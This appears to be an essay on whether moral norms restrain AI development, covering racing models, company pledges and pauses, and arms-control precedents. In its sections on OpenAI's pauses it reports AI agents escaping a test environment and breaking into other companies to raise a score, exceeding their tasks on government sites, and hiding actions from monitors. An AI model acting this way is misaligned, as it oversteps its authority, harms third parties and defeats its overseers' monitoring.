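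AI Impacts studied vaccine trials in which vaccinated volunteers are deliberately infected. These trials can show sooner whether a vaccine works, but ethics boards rarely allow them. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, estimates that not running them for COVID-19 led to the loss of between 100,000 and a million lives and at least $1 trillion. Korzekwa says more cautiously that they may have made the vaccines available more than a month sooner and saved many thousands of lives. He also doubts that the manufacturers would have earned much more, so the people who lost most were not the ones deciding whether to run the trials.

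Regulators have a reason to err toward caution. If they approve something that kills people, the public blames them, but few people notice a death that faster approval would have prevented. A child who goes blind for lack of vitamin A, for example, doesn't know that a modified crop might have helped. The same bias would help people who want to restrain AI, and could make them slow to notice if they were wrong.

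AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that rules can prevent innovation more easily than they can stop an existing technology from spreading. Copying a design is much easier than inventing it, and few countries have the money, skills and laws that inventors need. This favors limiting superintelligence before it is invented. But a LessWrong commenter replied that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, so governments will find AI harder to refuse than a nuclear reactor.

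Korzekwa adds that inspectors can easily recognize a reactor under construction, but may struggle to tell whether a data center is training an AI model or updating a search engine. He also thinks that even restraint as successful as that on nuclear power might not be enough for AI. Italy could do without reactors while France built 59, and Italians were mostly safe from the French ones. But refusing to build a superintelligence would not protect a country from one built elsewhere.

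## Restraint inside the AI companies

Many people who run AI companies know that a rival may build whatever they refuse to build, and some have held back anyway. Whether moral concerns continue to restrain them under competition depends partly on how much each company minds losing to another.

### When caution costs the lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

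A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI is safe. Every team gets 0 after a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Let s be a team's safety level, which is the chance that it avoids disaster if it wins. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.02. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so it gains 0.02 × s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases the risk of disaster is now 1 percentage point higher, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss whenever s is above 0.25, so both teams keep cutting precautions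 until s falls to 0.25, where the chance of disaster is 75%.

With an enmity of 0.5, winning is worth only half as much, and the teams stop cutting safety once it falls to 0.5. With an enmity of 0.25, they have no reason to cut it. This is because they are more willing to see a rival win safely, not because they fear disaster more. OpenAI promised something like this in its 2018 charter. If a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

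Distrust has much the same effect as enmity. A team that thinks its rival is careless has an extra reason to win, even if it wishes the rival well. Adding teams also makes the race more dangerous. With an enmity of 0.5, five teams would choose a safety level of only 0.2.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can take precautions only in proportion to its lead. Its safety level is the lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 therefore allows a safety level of 0.2 when enmity is 1 and 0.4 when enmity is 0.5.

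The model leaves out a lot, including laws, employees and the possibility of stopping. Some later work is more pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes conditions under which competitors race no matter how large the catastrophe would be. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a race leaves researchers less time to make each generation of AI safe before the next one arrives.

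### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to identify people and objects in drone footage, and Google supplied some of the software. The following spring, more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter telling their chief executive that the company "should not be in the business of war". About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

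Moral argument caused this withdrawal, but it worked because Google could not easily replace the engineers who made it. The contract was also small for Google, reportedly worth at least $9 million. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir, so the protest changed what Google did without stopping the military from using AI on drone footage.

Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, after six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika justified the decision by citing a global competition for leadership in AI and saying that democracies should lead. No law or incident had forced the change. By then employees also had less power over the company. In April 2024 Google had fired about 50 of them after protests against a cloud computing contract with Israel.

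### Two promises at Anthropic

Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising to pause training if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. On 24 February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this behavior, since only a team with a lead can be careful without falling behind. One can defend the change by arguing that a lone pause might let a less careful company get ahead. But the old promise mattered most in that situation, when Anthropic would lose its position by keeping it.

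Three days later, the Trump administration penalized Anthropic heavily for keeping a different promise. Anthropic's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). Military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

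Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their companies to resist the same pressure. But TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that both companies were negotiating for the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Meanwhile, the military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

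The courts have disagreed about the case. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California called the government's measures "illegal and baseless" and found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them. She pointed out that days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed forcing Anthropic to supply its technology, which made no sense if he thought the company was a saboteur (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*).

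On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority read this law as not requiring a bad motive. The government had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and feared it would refuse during a military operation. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

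The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. A commander needs to know that software will work, and many citizens would rather have elected officials than a company decide which lawful operations are acceptable. But if the ruling stands, the government can exclude a supplier whose moral limits affect how its product behaves, even if those limits are sincere. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

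This is the clearest case of an AI company accepting a large loss over a moral objection. Anthropic survived the loss and raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest stock market listing in history. Its reputation may even have helped it recruit. Amodei says many recruits joined because of a responsible practice the company was known for, and that rivals became more interested in a practice when they lost candidates over it.

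### Meetings with religious leaders

Foretek (2026) reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that Catholic theologians supported Anthropic in court, arguing that its position conforms with Catholic teaching, and that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials also asked for a rehearing. AI companies had already been seeking moral advice from religious leaders. In May 2026, representatives of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI met leaders of several faiths in New York for a "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable.

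Critics dismissed such meetings as public relations. The companies can choose whose advice to take, and the clergy who attend cannot delay a release. Defenders can answer that chatbots talk to millions of people about grief, guilt and marriage, which clergy know more about than most engineers do. That is a good reason to hold the meetings, but advice on how a chatbot should comfort a widow does not affect how fast a company builds the next model. It would be better evidence against the critics if a company gave up a profitable product because of what it heard at a meeting. None of the pauses later that year appears to have come from the meetings.

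### The July break-in and the employees' letter

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Nobody had told the agents to do this. They were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

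A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. The 1,171 people on the published list included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. Nolan (2026) soon reported a slightly higher total in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

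The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would need, because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their request is a public statement, which is level 1 on the scale of constraint. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who now works at Thinking Machines, said he signed partly to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. In Granovetter's terms, he was trying to help people with higher thresholds speak out.

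Unlike Google's employees in 2018, these employees had their bosses' support. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, though it placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future", according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter was easy for bosses to support because it required nothing of them, but it probably also made it easier for them to say more in September.

### Amodei's essay and his rivals' replies

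On 12 September, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that companies should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. In 2023, when models were too weak to act on their own or deceive people effectively, he had seen little sense in a slowdown. He changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies. He thought a more capable swarm of agents with similar flaws could have done catastrophic damage. Pressure from staff may have mattered too. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic days before the essay appeared, warning about losing control of AI, and another employee, Jon Benton, had left shortly before him, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

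Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours, the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's offer of employee-like access for outside evaluators. Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right". Hassabis linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry body that would test models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

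Such agreement between rivals suggests that they may be less hostile to each other, but public statements are weak evidence of that. None of the companies promised that day to train fewer or weaker models. Musk also had a financial reason to wish Anthropic well, since it is a major customer for his data centers (International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*). Researchers have proposed deliberately giving rivals such a reason. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) examines a clause under which companies promise in advance to share very large profits from AI. A company that expects a share of its rival's profits has less reason to cut precautions to beat that rival.

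Competition law may also discourage restraint. Competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel, so Amodei asked for antitrust waivers. Altman replied that companies could begin without them, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The companies signed the voluntary White House accord on 29 September.

In November, METR's researchers reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the heavy redactions in their report partly because the details could help other companies go faster. The racing model gives secrecy some support, because in the two-team race with an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster rises from 75% to about 83% if the teams learn each other's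 capabilities. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. Secrecy also makes it harder to check whether a company that promised to slow down is doing so.

### OpenAI's pauses

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) also attributes the pause to early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's own safety policy. OpenAI isolated its test environments better and monitored its agents more closely, which added an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it monitored. Meta was speeding up at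 the time, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites, according to Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele*. OpenAI tested its defenses by having teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked. It has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors.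 OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its working safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

Late that month OpenAI also canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the model had not met safety standards. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. Commercial interest and safety both favored canceling the release, since a business that asks an agent to update a spreadsheet does not want it to email the clients as well.

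Seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, just days before Anthropic's stock market debut (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to the public that was rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI research (ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*), the ability that had worried the signatories of the July letter.

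### How much time restraint has bought

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January. He said the company wanted stronger safeguards before it trained its next flagship model, and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to areas such as security and monitoring. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). If the account is accurate, this is the only 2026 pause that did not follow misbehavior by the company's own agents, though it came eleven days after Anthropic had raised its money.

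| Restraint | Main trigger | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge not to build AI for weapons | Moral protest by staff | June 2018 to February 2025 |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Worry about danger | September 2023 to February 2026 |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | Moral objection | Still in court |
| OpenAI's first training pause | Break-in by its own agents | Two weeks |
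| OpenAI's second training pause | Escape and intrusions by its own agents | About a week |
| OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in the company's own tests | Seven weeks until the next version |
| Anthropic's delay of pre-training | The company's own safety requirements | At least six weeks planned |

Moral objections led to limits on what customers could do with AI, and some lasted for years. The measures that slowed the building of stronger models mostly followed incidents and lasted weeks. OpenAI's two training pauses, for example, lasted about three weeks in total. Amodei has said that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could substantially reduce the risk.

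The pauses still did some good. OpenAI closed security holes that would have stayed open if training had continued, and the closer monitoring continued after training resumed. Evaluators with desks inside the companies may notice the next problem sooner. Agents that attack other businesses expose a company to lawsuits and lost customers, so it has its own reasons to want such improvements, but it has much less reason to give up a year's lead.

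In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects to Anthropic's whole strategy of trying to stay near the front so that others will copy its good practices, because this also encourages them to race toward superintelligence. Amodei could reply that nobody copies a company that has fallen far behind. The spread of embedded evaluators to OpenAI is some evidence for him, although rivals have so far been slower to copy Anthropic's delay.

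Amodei no longer thinks voluntary measures are enough. In his November essay, he calls for laws requiring audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may be. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford audits that small ones can't, according to an Axios article in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He may be right about the audits, but the waiting period would mostly burden companies that use their own models to build better ones, and Anthropic would be among the first to wait.

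## Moral norms between rival states

An American law that made companies wait before using a new model would not apply to a laboratory in Beijing. Many people who accept the case for slowing AI still oppose a slowdown because they expect China to continue development. No legislature can bind both countries, so a shared limit would have to rest on what each government expects of the other, on inspections, or on self-interest. Weapons are a hard test of moral norms because a country that gives up a weapon may face an enemy that still has it.

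### How a norm spreads

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of an international norm into three stages. First, advocates try to persuade governments that a practice is wrong. Henry Dunant, a Swiss businessman, did this after seeing the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859, and his campaign led to the Red Cross and the first Geneva Convention. If enough governments agree, others quickly adopt the norm to look respectable or to fit in, even without pressure at home. Finally, compliance becomes a habit and few people still debate the norm, as with women's right to vote.

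Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point between the first two stages at about a third of all states. Campaigners for women's suffrage took from 1848 to 1930 to win over 20 countries, and about 48 more followed in the next 20 years. Which states join also matters, because a ban on a weapon achieves little without the countries that make and use it. Finnemore and Sikkink call these critical states. They also cite research suggesting that norms spread best when they protect vulnerable people from physical harm and the link between cause and harm is short. A mine directly injures the child who steps on it, but experts still dispute whether training a more capable model would lead to a catastrophe.

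Letting women vote in 1893 did not make New Zealand weaker than its neighbors, so suffrage shows little about norms that could make a country lose a war.

### Why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argued in a 1999 article and a 2007 book that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why nuclear weapons have gone unused since Nagasaki. The United States fought long wars in Korea and Vietnam without using nuclear weapons, though its enemies there had none. In her account, a moral taboo developed after Hiroshima. President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, evidently saw it as an obstacle, and in 1953 they agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Later presidents accepted the taboo as a given.

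Skeptics note that after 1949 the Soviet Union, an ally of both enemies, could have retaliated. Nuclear weapons have also had few good military uses. Colin Powell, the top US general in the 1991 Gulf War, wrote in his memoir that he had ordered a study of nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops, and that the results convinced him such weapons were impractical on a battlefield.

If the aversion is a taboo, it should not depend on costs and benefits, as Washington Monthly's *Americans don't think that using nuclear weapons is a taboo* (2011) explains. Press, Sagan and Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) by giving Americans a mock news story in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb at a laboratory in Syria. The president could destroy the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and either would kill about 1,000 civilians. When both had a 90% chance of success, about 19%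 of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45%, about 51% did. According to Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where is the nuclear taboo* (2011), which discussed an early version of the study, most of those who still preferred conventional weapons worried about setting a precedent, not about morality.

Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, gave respondents a much stronger moral reason to reject a nuclear strike. In their story, Iran kills 2,403 Americans in an attack on an aircraft carrier, the same toll as at Pearl Harbor. The United States invades, but its advance stalls. The president can either march on Tehran, losing about 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrendering. About 56% of respondents preferred the bomb when it would kill 100,000 civilians, or five for each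 soldier it saved. When the toll rose to 2 million, 48% still preferred it. In both versions, about 59% said they would approve if the president dropped it.

Later studies found similar attitudes elsewhere. In 2022 Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino surveyed people in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and many respondents in all four countries accepted a nuclear strike if it would work better than the alternative. Schwartz (2024) examined the old assumption that foreigners would condemn a nuclear attack more strongly than the attacker's own citizens. He found surprisingly high support in countries friendly to the attacker.

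Other researchers doubt that these surveys measure what people would want in a real war. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the stories are fictitious and leave out real political stakes. The order of the questions also affects the answers. In 2020 Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated a version of the Iran story that used conventional bombs, and support for bombing the city fell when they first asked people to think about law and ethics. *Nuclear Shibboleths* calls the experimental evidence "impressive, if contested" and argues that the theory behind it is flawed.

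Tannenwald's theory is mainly about leaders, who may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. In 2018 Reid Pauly studied records of Cold War games in which American officials and experts acted out crises, and found that the players rarely chose to use them. The players may have felt a taboo or feared escalation, and the records don't fully show which. But the public's moral conviction seems unlikely to have prevented nuclear war. Public opposition to superintelligence could also weaken if a president announced that an enemy was months from building it.

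### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union simultaneously stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks on both. Her proposal became the freeze campaign, which the AI campaigners at Irreplaceable have taken as their model. People could support the freeze without trusting the Soviets, and the proposal was short enough to print on a ballot. About 160 Vermont town meetings endorsed it in March 1982, and up to a million people demonstrated in New York that June. In November, voters in eight of nine states approved it, although only 52% did in California.

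In May 1983 the US Catholic bishops approved a letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, by 238 votes to 9. They rejected any first use of nuclear weapons and tolerated nuclear deterrence only as a step toward disarmament. A draft had asked the superpowers to "curb" new weapons, but the bishops restored the earlier word, "halt". They judged particular military policies in more detail than *Magnifica Humanitas* judges AI policies.

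On 20 November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. It barely changed viewers' opinions on policy, according to surveys. Ronald Reagan, who had seen it in October, wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed".

The campaign did less well in Congress. In May 1983 the House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but three weeks later it voted to fund the MX, a new missile that a freeze would have stopped. The Senate rejected the freeze that October. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported the freeze. In polls, around three-quarters of Americans favored a freeze, but evidently few based their vote on it.

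In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, a level 4 limit on the scale of constraint.

Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed to this. Lawrence Wittner gives them much of the credit, and the timing of Reagan's first offer supports him. In November 1981, weeks after huge demonstrations in Western Europe, Reagan offered to cancel the missiles NATO planned to deploy there if the Soviets scrapped theirs. But some of his officials liked this "zero option" because they expected the Soviets to refuse it. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf also argues that the freeze campaign pushed Reagan into talks on longer-range weapons sooner than he wanted.

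However, Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons for years before the freeze campaign began. NATO deployed its missiles in 1983 despite the protests, and this gave the Soviets a reason to bargain. A freeze in 1982 would have prevented that deployment and left the Soviet missiles in place. Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, also wanted to spend less on weapons.

The freeze never happened, but the protesters probably helped to produce the American offer. Gorbachev accepted it mostly because it served his own interests. The Soviet Union had no free protest movement to pressure him, so the treaty is evidence that a superpower can accept a limit without one.

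### Landmines and the countries next to Russia

Six organizations started the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Governments first discussed mines under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, and in 1996 agreed only on weak restrictions. Canada then invited willing governments to write a complete ban outside that convention. By May 1997 about 60 states, roughly a third of the world's total, supported a ban, and 122 signed the treaty that December. This fits the tipping point model well, though Finnemore and Sikkink already knew about the landmine treaty when they proposed a third as the threshold.

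The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty, but the norm affected even some countries outside it. Legal trade in mines almost stopped, and the United States hardly used any after 1991. Recorded casualties worldwide fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine showed that complying with the Mine Ban Treaty had not become a habit for every member. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia, which used mines heavily in Ukraine, and their governments wanted mines for their own defense. Lithuania's parliament had voted to leave by 107 votes to 0.

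Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the mine ban treaty, and its foreign minister warned that leaving would make it easier for warring parties elsewhere to use mines. Norway's border with Russia is only about 200 kilometers long, while Finland's is more than 1,300, so Norway gave up less by staying. The norm survived in the more than 160 countries that remain in the treaty, most of which face no similar threat. In AI development, the United States and China are in Finland's position.

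### Thirteen years of talks about autonomous weapons

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human approval. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the operator may not know exactly what it will hit, or when. The coalition Stop Killer Robots has campaigned since 2013 to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest.

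The campaign has won large majorities at the United Nations. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution calling for more talks on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The United States joined the opponents a year later. In October 2026, 163 states supported a call to negotiate an instrument on these weapons, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). That is about 84% of the UN's members, far above the supposed tipping point of one third.

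Member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do about autonomous weapons. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, and any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Diplomats said that Russia's procedural objections had forced some formal sessions to be cancelled. Delegates argued over a few words until four on Saturday morning, then gave a group of experts two more years to write an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

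Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" because a binding treaty remains possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. Both descriptions are fair, but the governments have so far accepted no limit on the weapons themselves. Supporters could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for mines, and it might shame some countries that stayed out, but it would not bind several of the armies most likely to use the weapons.

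In 1995, members of the same convention did ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before these weapons had many victims. The United States later accepted the ban. This is encouraging for people who want to restrict superintelligence before anyone builds it. But armies could still use lasers for aiming and measuring distance, and blinding enemy soldiers would not have decided a war.

### What inspections add

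Biological weapons show that moral disgust alone can achieve little. President Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969, partly because he thought they had little military value for a country with nuclear weapons. A 1972 treaty banned them but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union, which had helped write the treaty, secretly expanded its program until it employed tens of thousands of people.

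The 1987 missile treaty had the strictest inspections either superpower had accepted. Inspectors visited missile bases, watched crews destroy missiles and kept a permanent watch outside a factory in each country. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned, and withdrew in 2019.

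| Restraint | What the norm did | What inspection did | What self-interest did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No use of nuclear weapons | Probably made leaders more reluctant | Little, since everyone would notice a nuclear attack | Leaders feared retaliation and a bad precedent | No use in war since 1945 |
| 1972 ban on biological weapons | Made open possession shameful | Nothing | The United States gave up little | Massive secret Soviet program |
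| 1987 missile treaty | Helped to produce the first American offer | Confirmed the destruction of 2,692 missiles | Both sides removed a threat and saved money | Lasted until 2019 |
| 1997 landmine treaty | Won over most countries and reduced trade | Very little, beyond reports by governments and campaigners | Most members faced no invasion | Five members bordering Russia left |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Produced large UN majorities | Nothing yet | Leading military powers want to keep their options | No binding limit |

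A calculation shows how these causes can work together. Suppose a government assigns a value of 3 to the outcome where both it and its rival stop building superintelligence, 1 to the outcome where both race, and 0 to the outcome where it alone stops. If racing alone were worth 4, because the winner would dominate, the government should race whatever its rival does. If racing alone were worth only 2, because even the winner might lose control of the AI, the best choice would depend on p, the chance that the rival stops. Stopping is then worth 3p, and racing is worth 2p + 1 × (1 − p), or p + 1, so the government should stop if p is above 0.5.

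Convincing a government that superintelligence is dangerous could lower the value it places on winning from 4 to 2. Inspections could raise p. A moral norm might do a little of both, since a leader who thinks the project is wrong would want to win less, and a leader who believes the rival agrees has more reason to trust the rival. But if leaders still believe winning is worth 4, even perfect inspections won't make them want to stop.

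### What Trump and Xi agreed

Before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. At the summit, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that American and Chinese teams had discussed AI during trade talks a few days earlier.

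The United States and China agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House announcement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) promised another exchange by November. It gave no start date for the channel and did not specify which incidents the channel would cover.

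Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* that he expects the channel to cover serious harm, such as an AI accidentally launching a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, told VOA he thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. According to the article, Chris McGuire, a former US official, thinks these modest results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows.

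In November, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also include sharing methods of testing AI (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the meeting on 19 November, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment, covering only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

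No written statement from the Shenzhen talks includes the new promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported Xi saying more generally that the two countries should keep AI under human control (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). The promise is level 2 at most. It would still allow a general to approve an operation and let software choose every target. Neither president would want a machine to start a war between them, so each could make this promise out of self-interest.

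Neither government agreed to slow the development of AI. Bessent said the understanding would not affect the competition. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad. At a regional summit in Shenzhen that week, Trump said "we have to be careful" about superintelligence but opposed any "globalist regulation" of it.

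### What Chinese leaders say about AI risk

Chinese officials talk about the dangers of AI more readily than Trump does. In January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos that a driver needs working brakes before stepping on the accelerator. That April, Xi told other senior leaders that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. An official safety framework published in September 2025 covers the risk that humans lose control of AI. Andrew Yao, China's most famous computer scientist, signed the Statement on Superintelligence.

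China also regulates AI products strictly and has promised to join international bodies on AI, but its government is not asking for a pause. Under a plan from August 2025, it aims to have AI agents and devices in use across 90% of key parts of the economy and society by 2030. In the talks on autonomous weapons, China has supported a ban but defines the banned weapons so narrowly that hardly any real system would qualify.

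China's leaders face little visible public pressure over AI, and in surveys, Chinese respondents are far more positive about it than Americans. If China accepted a limit, it would almost certainly be because its leaders had concluded that superintelligence threatened their control, as Gorbachev concluded that his missiles cost more than they were worth. The Chinese Communist Party cares a great deal about staying in control, so this is a more plausible route to a treaty than a shared idea of human dignity.

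### Could inspectors check a limit on training?

A missile is easy to count, but an AI model is a file. Most proposals would therefore have inspectors monitor the chips that train models. California's frontier AI law starts to apply to a model when its developer has used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training. To reach 10²⁶ in 90 days, a developer needs about 32,000 of them:

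10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 32,000

With cooling, they would use about 45 megawatts, as much as a small city. A foreign government could probably spot such a site from satellite images and its electricity use.

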